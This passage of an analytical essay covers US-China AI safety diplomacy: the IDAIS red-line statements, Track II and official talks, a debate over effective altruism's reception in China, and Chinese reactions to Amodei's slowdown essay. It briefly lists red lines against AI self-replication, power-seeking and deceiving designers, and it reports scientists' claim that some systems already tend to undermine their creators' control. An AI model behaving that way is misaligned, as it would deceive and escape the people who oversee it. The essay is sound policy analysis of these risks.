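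At first, the four founders asked for different things. In *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an announcement of the Oxford meeting by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, Bengio wants developers to demonstrate that their approach is safe before they train a system, and Russell adds that those who can't do this may not build it. Zhang asks for heavy investment in safety research, and Yao for a global community that works together. Hardly anyone in either country would object to Zhang's and Yao's requests, but five months later both signed a list of things that no AI system should be able to do.

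### The Beijing red lines

Participants spent the first day in Beijing on research and possible regulation, and finished with the text now known as IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It contains five prohibitions:

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
- None should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
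- None should give anyone substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction, or break the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- None should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- None should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

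A regulator could not apply this list as it stands, because somebody would have to decide when an increase in power is undue or how much help with a weapon is substantial. Forbidding an ability also differs from forbidding an action. A laboratory can test before release whether a model can copy itself, but it may not learn that a model seeks power until the model has tried to gain it. The signers knew the list was unfinished and called for methods of measuring each line to be developed before there was a real risk of crossing it.

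To enforce the lines, the signers proposed that governments register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds. Developers would have to show that a system would not cross the lines, rather than regulators having to prove that it would. A country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. The signers also wanted AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Neither the United States nor China has adopted anything close to this package.

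The next day the scientists took the text to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the executives included Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the start-up 01.AI, and that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". Up to that point, Track II had worked as intended. But the organisers do not name the officials, and hosts are usually polite about their guests' ideas, so the enthusiasm may not have meant support.

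The scientists later reported that AI had moved quickly towards the red lines. In Shanghai in 2025, they declared that some systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' attempts to control them, which is close to what the red line on deception forbids. In London in 2026, they wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. No government had adopted the red lines, so companies faced no automatic consequence if their systems approached or crossed one.

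### A change of subject in London

The London signers wrote mainly about criminals, terrorists and lone individuals who might use AI to attack hospitals or power grids, or to design a pathogen. They expected people with very few resources to acquire some state-level hacking abilities within a year. Loss of control, the central worry in Shanghai, appears only near the end of the text, among future dangers. This focus on misuse makes cooperation easier, because governments that agree on little else all fear terrorists. It also moves the dialogues somewhat away from loss of control, the danger that first brought the outreach to China.

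The Chinese signers did endorse a proposal for a legal agreement between governments and developers, with thresholds that would trigger a delay. According to the statement, tests before release matter particularly for open-weight models, because nobody can recall one after people have downloaded it. The agreement would heavily burden China's AI companies, so a Chinese professor's signature on the statement is better evidence of concern than a signature on a general sentence about extinction.

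Tsinghua's AI industry institute published the statement in English and in an official Chinese translation in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), but the two versions differ in places. The English has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, which looks like a translation error. A more important difference is in a footnote defining "non-state actors". In English, they are individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental bodies that intend to misuse AI and have the means. In Chinese, they are people acting without a government's authorisation. A hacking group that works for a government on the side could fall under one definition and not the other, so diplomats would have to settle the difference if they wanted to turn the statement into an agreement.

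### Who comes to these meetings?

No employee of DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot signed any of the first four statements, though Zhipu, StepFun and ByteDance were represented. Sam Bowman of Anthropic was the only signer from a leading American developer. The dialogues have therefore been better at bringing professors together than at reaching the people who decide when to release a model.

The same few people also turn up at other meetings. In May 2026 scientists met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the report of that meeting, lists a steering committee of 14, including Bengio, Russell, Tegmark, Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. Meeting repeatedly helps, because people are franker with colleagues they know. But ten statements signed by the same dozen Chinese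 experts are not evidence that concern has spread beyond them.

The World AI Conference in Shanghai gives them a larger audience. It is China's biggest AI gathering, a public event where companies show their products. The 2025 dialogue ended in Shanghai the day before that year's conference opened. Concordia runs a safety forum at the conference. According to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, the 2026 speakers included Bengio, Zhou, Xue, the American sociologist Alondra Nelson and the United Nations technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, and they discussed open-weight models and AI that improves itself. Xi attended the conference for the first time that year. His visit shows how much AI matters to the Party, and it made the conference a better place to be heard. He would presumably have come even without a safety forum.

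### Concordia's visit to OpenAI

A Concordia delegation visited the United States in October 2026. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises Politico's report of 18 November on the trip. The delegation briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on China's approach to AI safety. Concordia also met technology companies in New York and Washington, and took part in an invitation-only conference in Berkeley and events around the United Nations General Assembly. Google DeepMind had joined discussions that Concordia hosted.

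Tse and Kwan Yee Ng said they had talked about Chinese research, safety concerns and whether countries could coordinate to slow the development of ever more powerful systems. According to Ng, the American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same. They also asked how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks.

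The question about slowing down was the right one, because in the payoff example a country that fears AI holds back only if it expects the other country to do the same. Nobody at Concordia can answer it for Beijing, and Maxwell does not report Ng's reply. But an informed guess could still matter to an engineer in the room who thinks the work is dangerous and carries on only because they believe China would never stop. If a well-connected visitor from Beijing thinks China might stop, that engineer has a reason to reconsider.

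OpenAI was already interested in official cooperation. In May, *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S* (Fox Business) reported that the company supported an American-led governance body that would include China. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, had suggested linking the AI safety institutes that countries were setting up. In September, *OpenAI exec is 'cautiously optimistic' about the US working with China* (Capelouto, 2026) quoted a company executive who called communication between the US and China a "starting place".

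### Official talks from Geneva to Washington

American officials wanted talks before Chinese officials did. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a veteran of the Biden administration recalls that it pushed hard to put AI on the leaders' agenda and at first got "a cold shoulder". Beijing resented American export controls and the atmosphere of competition. By this account, it changed its approach after realising that the rest of the world expected leadership from the two strongest countries and that it would give up little by talking.

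The American and Chinese governments met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted. Later that year the countries agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Official discussion of AI risks then stopped for two years. According to the same ChinaTalk account, the Trump administration dismissed AI safety entirely when it took office.

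Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to restart their governments' dialogue on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), refers to developing AI and improving its governance but names no risks. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, wanted to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, as Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports, and he counted the planned talks among the summit's three most important achievements. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, however, lists AI among the critical issues that got "only a light touch".

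The talks took longer to arrange than the four to eight weeks Bessent had predicted. In July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that he would lead the American delegation in September. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the talks took place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. According to the article's headline, Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the time.

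At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI and to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The White House also announced that both leaders would now say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term names Bostrom's subject, but its adoption doesn't show that either president accepted his argument.

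### Can anyone trace an official text to the scientists?

In FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Zhang Ya-Qin calls the dialogues' statements a "critical and credible source" for many governments' policies and regulations, including China's. He is well placed to know, but he also helped found the series, and he names no law or regulation in that remark. Convincing evidence would be an official text that cites the statements or shares an unusual phrase with them, or testimony from an official who drafted such a text.

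The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons is the most concrete result of official talks so far, but it probably did not come from the dialogues, since none of the five red lines concerns who decides to launch a nuclear weapon. Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution had been holding separate Track II talks on military AI since 2019, and those talks are a more likely source, if the agreement came from any unofficial meeting.

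Bessent's concern with non-state actors is a closer match. Less than a month before Trump went to Beijing, the London signers had asked governments to recognise this threat and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility. But new American models gave Bessent a more obvious reason to worry. The Carnegie Endowment noted that week that these models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Bessent had already warned that AI could be used to attack American banks. He and the scientists were probably reacting to the same models.

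Earlier proposals may also have led to the September channel for incidents. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from Venice in 2024, recommended incident reporting and contingency plans. Two Chinese scholars came closer to what the governments later agreed. Concordia's May newsletter quotes Xiao Qian, deputy director of Fu's centre, who proposed ways for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents because a malfunctioning system could look like a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University suggested incident reporting and crisis communication. The idea could have passed from the dialogues to the Chinese government through Fu's colleagues, but diplomats hardly needed scientists to suggest it, since rival powers have been setting up hotlines since the Cuban missile crisis.

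Official Chinese wording is easier to trace. Just before the May summit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected foreign policy think tank, wrote that the two countries should build "constructive strategic stability" in AI. In September, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) used the same phrase for what Xi and Trump had agreed about the relationship as a whole. The think tank may have been repeating a government slogan rather than coining it. Either way, the phrase is the language of foreign policy specialists, and nothing in the scientists' five statements has spread in a comparable way.

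That think-tank essay does draw on scientific cooperation in one place. It cited the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review chaired by Bengio and commissioned by governments at Bletchley, to show that AI was advancing quickly and that its risks had become global. The essay also warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. A think-tank essay is not a government decision, but officials read such essays.

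The red lines have mostly spread among people who already agreed with them. The Venice signers referred to the Beijing list. An article on an OECD website cites the dialogues as part of a growing consensus, and the 2025 framework by Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory also uses the term "red lines". Tse and Zhou, who lead those two organisations, both took part in the Shanghai dialogue that year. The dialogues may well have influenced the framework, but nobody is yet required to follow the red lines.

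### Objections to talking

Nobody disputes that the scientists cannot make commitments for Beijing. The contributors in Singapore took part as individuals, and Cai insists that China would not accept standards "defined unilaterally by the US". Defenders answer that the meetings were always meant to prepare for official talks. That argument became stronger in 2026, once there were official talks to prepare for.

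Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* raises a harder problem, that governments may be unable to carry out what their leaders endorse. A summit creates "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds, balance economic interests against security and authorise the next step. The September agreement largely fits that description. This suggests that the scientists would do more good by agreeing in advance on what counts as an incident and how to test whether a model has crossed a threshold than by writing a sixth general statement.

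Some critics doubt that Chinese institutions could be trusted to apply any such test. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that China was especially prone to AI accidents, and pointed to Beijing's record of mishandling disasters. Chinese regulators answer to the Party and cannot easily stop a project its leaders want. The dialogues show this difficulty, since two signers in Shanghai came from a research academy under the industry ministry, which promotes the industry the academy evaluates. The scientists propose relying less on trust. In Venice they called for research into ways to verify the safety claims of developers and states, with penalties for countries that did not comply. Such methods would let Americans and Chinese check each other's conduct without having to believe each other's regulators,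 but they are still largely at the research stage.

Talks may also let China's government send a respected professor to sign a warning in Venice, take credit for it and change nothing at home. The government could also use promises on safety to win concessions. Carnegie supports official talks but considers scepticism about them appropriate, and it shares this second worry. It wants Washington to refuse any deal that trades advanced chips for Chinese promises on safety, as Washington did in 2024. The risk is smaller in the scientists' meetings, because professors don't control chip exports. A signed public statement can also be awkward for a government that ignores it, because Chinese colleagues and foreign journalists can quote it later.

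Others fear that useful knowledge will leak. The House of Representatives' committee on China, chaired by the Republican John Moolenaar, complained in 2024 that joint research with American universities had helped China's military. The committee was not criticising the safety dialogues, but the same worry applies to some of their proposals. A method for making models more reliable also makes them better products, and a detailed test of whether a model can help to build a weapon might reveal something about the weapon. Lists of red lines and plans for a hotline carry little of this risk, but joint technical work carries more. The London signers asked that research on biological defence avoid advancing the means of attack.

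Former American officials turn this objection around. They argue that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, as *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported in July 2026. Americans who know which dangers worry Chinese engineers, and which tests Chinese laboratories can run, can better judge whether China is racing or would keep an agreement. The argument doesn't depend on Chinese goodwill, so it may persuade people in Washington who would never sign a statement about global public goods. But Chinese officials can read it too, and if they conclude that the talks are a way to find out where China is weak, they have good reason to send diplomats instead of engineers, as they did in Geneva.

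## Did effective altruism and rationalism get in the way of the message?

Professors who met in Venice or Shanghai could discuss AI risk without hearing about effective altruism. Students and junior researchers were more likely to learn about the subject through the movement's groups and websites. In spring 2023 Lao Mein, the Chinese LessWrong user who had also doubted that Beijing wanted a treaty, argued that these groups were putting people off.

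Lao Mein made the case in two posts. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* appeared in late April 2023, and *AI Safety in China*, whose full title adds "Part 2", followed on 22 May. The second post is unrelated to Concordia's newsletter of the same name. Lao Mein had worked only at smaller companies, had finished one semester of graduate study and wanted a career in AI safety. The posts are therefore useful as a report from someone the outreach was meant to attract, but poor evidence of what senior scientists thought.

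### Five years and no field

Lao Mein wrote that Chinese effective altruists had been field-building for at least five years, "and I see no field." Their forums were full of expatriates and people living outside China, who mostly wrote in English and repeated or translated Western ideas. In the second post, Lao Mein guessed that 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety, most of them expatriates and effective altruists, and that fewer than ten people worked on technical alignment.

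These were one person's guesses in May 2023, and they depend on what counts as safety. Including Chinese researchers who worked on robustness and interpretability would give a much larger number. A search of effective altruist forums will also mostly find effective altruists. The Carnegie Endowment describes worried Chinese scientists, which contradicts Lao Mein's claim that only the expatriates had taken up the subject.

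Five years is also a short time to create a field. Abroad, about 15 years passed between Yudkowsky's early attempts to design a benevolent AI and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". China's borders were largely closed for almost three of the five years whose results disappointed Lao Mein. A Chinese advocate of AI safety replied that the criticism was unfair to the people doing the work, and that effective altruism had been much less mainstream five years earlier even in the United States. Slow growth alone doesn't show whether Chinese listeners disliked the movement or had barely encountered it.

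Lao Mein's first explanation was a shortage of go-betweens who knew both Western effective altruism and Chinese technical circles. Lao Mein's example was the founder who was funding China's only technical alignment group himself. Lao Mein didn't understand why Chinese effective altruists weren't funding him, and suspected that each side assumed the other would have been in touch if money was needed. Someone from the group then commented that a lack of funding was slowing their work, which used mathematical logic to study "ontological crises", in which an AI's picture of the world changes so much that its goal no longer clearly refers to anything. An introduction to a donor might have solved this problem, regardless of anyone's views on altruism.

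### The trouble with altruism

Lao Mein's main explanation had changed by the second post, four weeks later. Lao Mein now called effective altruism a "toxic brand" in China and blamed the idea of altruism itself rather than any one of the movement's beliefs.

In the comments, Lao Mein wrote that people respect someone who volunteers to work extra hard at their own job but find volunteering for a local charity childish, because a person whose time was worth anything would not give it away. Chinese acquaintances had said much the same about an American who went to college hoping to change the world. They found the altruism embarrassing, though they did not doubt that the world could change, since a Chinese scientist may have grandparents who were peasant farmers and parents who worked in industry. Donating also seemed naive to Lao Mein, who had lived comfortably on $12,000 a year, came from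 a family that had once managed on a fraction of that, and saw no reason to give money to people who were better off.

This is partly a misunderstanding. The people in extreme poverty whom effective altruists try to help live on far less than $12,000 a year, and effective altruists themselves often scorn volunteering at the local charity, as one reader noted. But the movement is still at a disadvantage if it has to explain this before anyone will listen.

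Other commenters looked for historical reasons. One thought that many Chinese families remembered sophisticated people who had claimed to act for everyone's benefit and then cheated them, and that most people would have nothing against altruists who did not claim status or moral authority. Another said that communist campaigns for selflessness had taught people to fake it, which made conspicuously generous people look suspicious. A Westerner who had done business in China said that people there used to consider Western ideals hypocritical, and that some had more recently decided that young Westerners were sincere but crazy. Someone else mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, a large donor to effective altruist causes whose cryptocurrency exchange had collapsed in November 2022, though that was a reason for distrust in any country.

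Some of the evidence commenters cited was poor. They pointed to Chinese bystanders who had ignored injured strangers, and to a Nanjing court case in which a man who took an old woman to hospital had to pay for her treatment. Those stories are about fear of being blamed, and a person who is afraid of a lawsuit may still admire those who help. Since 2017, Chinese law has protected rescuers from such claims.

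Catherine J. Wang, who had looked for co-organisers for an effective altruism group in China, described a milder obstacle in a Chinese-language post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Drawing on the author Lin Yutang, she wrote that Chinese individualism centres on the family rather than the person, so people look after their own households and seldom think about giving to charity or helping others effectively. She did not describe contempt for altruism, and she evidently thought her own group still had a chance.

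A few small projects also suggest that altruism can attract people in China. The anonymous group that builds local effective altruist communities says on Manifund that most of its current funding comes from wealthy individuals in China. In the last semester of the fellowship at New York University's Shanghai campus, nine of 12 participants attended every meeting and 11 said they would definitely recommend it. About four pledged to donate a tenth of their income or tried out a similar pledge, and one was seriously considering a career in AI safety. These students had chosen to apply, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of Chinese opinion in general.

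A new research field does not need general approval, though. China has so many engineers that if even one in a thousand found the movement's moral arguments inspiring, they could fill several laboratories. The contempt of the rest would matter more for Lao Mein's aim, which was to change what the elite thinks.

### Was rationalism needed?

Lao Mein thought Chinese people would accept rationalism more easily than effective altruism, but saw no use for it because colleagues already understood the problem and "just want to be paid to solve it."

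One commenter thought parts of rationalism would fit in well if carefully adapted, and suggested forecasting, cognitive biases and ways of raising human intelligence. The commenter called Yudkowsky's original essays "wildly inappropriate" for this purpose, and worried that rationality might catch on without AI safety, which would waste the opportunity. Another commenter agreed and suggested starting with Confucius, Mencius, Mozi, Zhuangzi and Xunzi, a list they credited to GPT-4.

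A better defence came from a reader who said that alignment is hard in ways that LessWrong's writers had spent years explaining, and that many clever people who lack those ideas "bounce off" the subject. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* lends this some support, finding the public remarks of Huang Tiejun and two other scientists broadly reasonable but sometimes fuzzy, as if nobody had attacked them the way LessWrong users attack one another's arguments. But students can learn to argue like that in a seminar, without joining a community or reading its fiction.

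Lao Mein begged readers never to translate Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, not knowing that a translation already existed. A commenter argued that strange material attracts a few unusual people and drives away many ordinary ones. That can be worthwhile in America, where fans of odd fiction are often programmers, but a mistake in a place where the best programmers would rather not be seen with it.

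The discussion under the second post provided an example. Lao Mein had asked for advice on building a safety field without the movement's baggage. One of the longest replies recommended that Chinese researchers practise a technique for tuning their own thinking, which the commenter said could make a person smarter within a day or even an hour. The same commenter also warned that combining such techniques was dangerous. This advice might well have put off a Chinese engineer who had come to read about alignment jobs.

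### Hire people instead of persuading them

When Lao Mein told coworkers about AI risk, most said it sounded really interesting and that they would consider changing jobs if a company working on it paid well, then shrugged and went back to work. They seldom denied or minimised the risk.

Lao Mein therefore wanted funders to pay Chinese researchers to work on alignment instead of paying people to talk about it in China. The researchers should be free to explore, preferably in a subject that outsiders can easily recognise as serious, such as interpretability. Good salaries would give the field prestige, and the researchers would tell their friends about it. As the community grew, elite opinion would shift, and policy would eventually follow because the government listens to experts. Lao Mein cared more about this effect on opinion than about the research results.

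Lao Mein estimated that competent graduates with machine-learning skills cost upwards of $30,000 a year and the best ones more than $100,000, while a star researcher might want a few million. Lao Mein's "gut feeling" was that ten graduates doing technical work in Shanghai would do more to build a field than ten expatriates doing field-building in Beijing. The ten graduates would cost between $300,000 and about $1 million a year, before computers and supervision. That was far more than the anonymous group on Manifund could afford, but a small sum for Open Philanthropy.

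The movement's hiring habits got in the way. According to Lao Mein, effective altruists applied "vague purity tests" to make sure safety researchers would never go on to work on capabilities (making AI more powerful), and Chinese researchers found this extremely offensive. The tests have a reasonable purpose, since a charity does not want to train people who then speed up the development it fears. But a researcher who failed one might have been the right person to bring safety methods to DeepSeek or Alibaba. Lao Mein also hoped to recruit bright people recently laid off by technology companies, many of whom would already have worked on capabilities.

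Some readers doubted that money would buy the right work. Critics had already complained that field-building elsewhere brought in people who made no progress on the central problem, and high pay might attract more of them. People who join for the salary can also leave for a higher one, and AI companies can outbid any charity for top researchers. Those who left for a Chinese AI company would at least bring some knowledge of safety with them. Lao Mein admitted to a possible bias about pay, having worked only in small companies. The plan would also have created the kind of job its author hoped to get.

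Lao Mein said the Chinese government would most likely do nothing about such a project, because it did not care about the subject. This overlooks the law on foreign nonprofits, which applies whether or not officials care.

One reader suggested setting up alignment departments inside existing technology companies, which would avoid the difficulty, and Lao Mein liked the idea. Another proposed free coding classes at which the teacher would also discuss AI. This commenter took the idea from foreign religious groups that had offered English lessons in Albania, and assumed the groups had done so mainly to win recruits. That is a poor model for China, where police monitor missionaries.

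### Do Chinese leaders take ideas seriously?

Lao Mein wrote in the second post that Chinese elites "think like engineers and tend to take ideas seriously." In the next paragraph, Lao Mein compared an American proposal to restrict AI to a Saudi king phoning the White House to ask for limits on social media to prevent the end of the world. One reader called this a contradiction and asked why elites so open to ideas would not respond to a coherent argument from an American president.

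Lao Mein answered that rational arguments could influence Beijing, but mostly when Chinese experts made them. There was "no Chinese Eliezer Yudkowsky", Lao Mein wrote, and no sane politician would trust alarm on the internet over the country's own specialists. This resolves most of the contradiction, since an engineer can be open to a strange idea and still want to know which other engineers believe it. It also explains why Lao Mein emphasized hiring so heavily, since hiring would produce those experts. But it weakens the complaint about effective altruism, because if Beijing discounts any foreign argument until Chinese experts endorse it, better branding would not have helped much with officials.

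Before the end of May, several well-known Chinese scientists had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, and a commenter asked Lao Mein whether this changed anything. It should have, because respected Chinese scientists were now willing to say publicly that AI might cause human extinction, without anyone having to overpay them. However, a few signatures do not show that Chinese experts in general were convinced.

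Lao Mein claimed that China could not accept second place because of the Century of Humiliation, the period from the 1840s to the 1940s when foreign powers repeatedly invaded it and forced concessions. The same critic called this a tired trope and thought recent American restrictions on technology better explained Chinese distrust. A commenter who had lived in Putin's Russia found the claim believable, because Russian state media use a similar story about the 1990s. This is a reasonable point about how such governments justify themselves, but it does not show what agreements either government would sign. Lao Mein was also uncertain, and wrote that Beijing might agree to an AI disarmament treaty within six months, or seize private chips for a national project, or both.

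The posts' claims about altruism have the same weakness. A reader of the first post complained that it offered almost no evidence, not even from Chinese newspapers, and asked for links. The Chinese advocate of AI safety, who had not lived in the country since 2015, pointed out that China is very large and has many kinds of people. The advocate knew many young Chinese people who cared about equality, freedom and altruism, and mentioned the popular interview in *Sanlian Life Weekly*. Lao Mein knew some engineers, and the advocate knew people who shared a reformer's interests. Both may have described their own friends accurately, but neither had a representative sample.

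Another reader attributed the lack of safety work in China almost entirely to the language barrier, and expected Chinese audiences to be about as receptive as Western ones once somebody presented the arguments competently. The language barrier could explain why groups that worked in English attracted mainly expatriates, but not why senior scientists who already knew Bostrom's arguments had not taken up the problem.

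### Brand, motive and method

Lao Mein and the commenters argued about three claims as if they were one. The first is that people dislike the names "effective altruism" and "rationalism" or their associations. The second is that people dislike the motive and feel uneasy when asked to choose a career for the good of strangers. The third is that the method is wrong, because talks and reading groups achieve less than jobs. Any of these could be true without the others, and each would call for a different change. A new name would be enough if the names were the only problem, but it would not help an engineer who finds the subject interesting and cannot get paid to work on it.

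The fellowship in Shanghai kept the movement's terms out of its advertising, and students still came. Changing the advertising did not prevent trouble with the university committee that approves student clubs, which worried about foreign influence because of the group's strong ties to an effective altruist organisation in Oxford. The organiser eventually paused the programme indefinitely, partly because of the committee's concerns.

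In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, host Nathan Labenz describes two weeks in China in July 2026. The safety researchers he met were mostly conventional professors. He asked one, who had published a great deal on safety, whether colleagues compared their estimates of the probability of doom over lunch. The professor said no and wondered whether Americans really did. "AI 2027" was "too political" for them. Yet at the launch of a safety centre at Tsinghua, speakers cited as models Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, shared workplaces for safety researchers with close links to the communities behind the outreach. Labenz also found a Chinese paper on the gap between what a model does and what it internally represents, and called its opening "a total LessWrong cultural victory".

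Labenz went to events where he was likely to meet sympathetic people, and he cannot name the people he met. Still, the professors' reactions suggest that Chinese researchers can admire the movement's technical organisations while finding its social habits odd. If so, "toxic" is too strong a word for the brand as a whole.

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would send students the same invitation to an AI safety course and vary only the sponsor, naming a Tsinghua professor, an effective altruist group, a LessWrong group or nobody. Such a study is feasible, since Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University about the risks of AI. With as many students, about 257 would see each version. If 20% applied when the professor was the sponsor and 10% when the effective altruists were, the difference would be very unlikely to be chance.

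Chinese commenters disagreed about which of the movement's ideas put people off. One thought a conservative appeal to the survival of humanity would work, but that listeners would reject talk of mind uploading, life extension or minimising suffering. Lao Mein had found it far easier to persuade people of mind uploading and life extension than of ending factory farming, because the first two were technology and did not ask for altruism.

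People don't need to be altruists to fear AI. An AI that killed everyone would kill the listener's own children, which should matter to the family-centred people Wang described. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that common sense about such dangers is much the same everywhere, and cites a Chinese saying, 人同此心,心同此理, which means roughly that people feel and reason alike. But self-interest is a much weaker reason to work on the problem than to want it solved. One more researcher would barely change a family's chance of survival, and a career in an obscure field could cost that family a lot of money. People therefore need another reason to take the job, such as altruism, curiosity or a good salary.

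To test the claim about motive, researchers could keep the sponsor the same and vary the reason given in the invitation. Some students would read about future generations, some about their own families, some about an interesting technical problem and some about well-paid jobs. Applications would be better evidence than stated opinions, because people may hide an unfashionable motive. The test would also have to run in America or Britain, because most American engineers want to be paid, just as Lao Mein's coworkers did. One commenter joked that the Chinese were only being honest about preferences that Westerners show through their behaviour.

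Lao Mein was right that people need a recognised career. Labenz reports that China has nothing like America's safety nonprofits, and that most of the research comes from universities and some from companies, where people have ordinary jobs and titles. That does not settle whether foreign outreach helped to create those jobs. Lao Mein wanted funders to create them deliberately, but there is no public record of anyone trying this in China on the scale proposed in the second post.

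A fair trial would match similar universities in pairs, fund research posts at one and spend the same amount on courses and events at the other. After three or four years, the organisers would count the people working on safety at each. They would leave out anyone the project paid, because Lao Mein's claim was that funded researchers would draw in their friends, and counting the funded researchers themselves would not test it. The trial might also show that each method needs the other. Lao Mein's coworkers said they would consider a well-paid job in AI safety, but only after Lao Mein had explained what AI safety was.

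## Why do many in Chinese AI distrust the warnings?

Lao Mein's coworkers were mostly indifferent to AI risk in 2023. When American AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, some people in Chinese AI were furious, largely because the best-known appeal came from a company that also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. Others didn't object to who was making the appeal, but doubted that AI would escape control in China. Some people abroad want Chinese researchers to take the danger seriously, but object to funding efforts to persuade them because they fear the Chinese government would see it as subversion.

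### A slowdown and a chip ban in one essay

On 12 September, less than two weeks before the expected summit between Xi and Trump, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on AI. He proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would "require cooperation with China" (The News International, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). He wrote that America and everyone else would be in serious danger if China took the lead in AI, a warning the Chinese foreign ministry called fearmongering (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026).

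Lin (2026) interviewed Chinese engineers and safety specialists for *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* and reports that many people in China considered the proposal self-serving. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Lin that it looked hypocritical from a Chinese perspective, because China already felt held back by the export controls that Amodei supports. Ng promotes AI safety in Beijing, so her remark shows how awkward the essay was for the Chinese people most likely to agree with its warnings.

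The chip controls seem to have caused more offence than the talk of extinction. On 10 September *Global Times*, a Party-controlled newspaper, reported soberly that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026) gives the text in English on his blog. A few days later, Lin reports, the paper treated Amodei's warnings as part of a Cold War script and emphasised his demand for tighter export controls. Two articles are a small sample, and the approaching summit may also have affected the tone.

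Amodei's requests are consistent if you accept his premises. In a January essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", he had warned that the Party had a clear path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". Someone who believes this will want America to have a comfortable lead before it slows down, and chip controls help preserve that lead.

In Beijing, a pause combined with restrictions on chipmaking equipment looks like an offer to freeze the contest while America is ahead. Scott Alexander thought a pause would favour China because its engineers could spend the time improving their chips. Amodei wanted to deny them the equipment to do so, which would remove the part of a pause most likely to appeal to Beijing. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals while Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc, but those treaties did not require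 one side to accept second place in the technology it considered most important. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told The News International that China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

### Older grievances

Chinese developers had been angry with Amodei before. According to Coinlive's *why anthropic ceo is hostile to deepseek and chinese ai*, many Chinese practitioners lost their most basic respect for him and his company overnight after he defended export controls in an essay about DeepSeek. Before that, Anthropic had a considerable following among them.

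Anthropic's military work was another reason for suspicion. *Anthropic and the Trump Administration in Direct Confrontation*, by Yao and Li (2026) of Fudan University in Shanghai, describes Amodei shaking hands with defence officials at the Pentagon in July 2025, when Claude became the first commercial language model on classified American military networks. The paper is about Anthropic's later quarrel with the US government over guardrails, so Yao and Li knew that the company did not simply follow Washington, but they still asked who gets to define AI safety.

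Anthropic has also accused Moonshot, a Chinese competitor, of copying it. In February 2026 it said it had found more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude linked to Moonshot, and hundreds of fake accounts. A White House official later accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by secretly distilling Anthropic's models, which means training a model on their output. China's commerce ministry replied that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and accused the Americans of double standards, according to DW's *美国警告制裁中国AI公司 北京反控美企蒸馏模型并威胁反制*. Whether or not the accusations are true, Anthropic is a business rival to the Moonshot engineers who hear its safety warnings.

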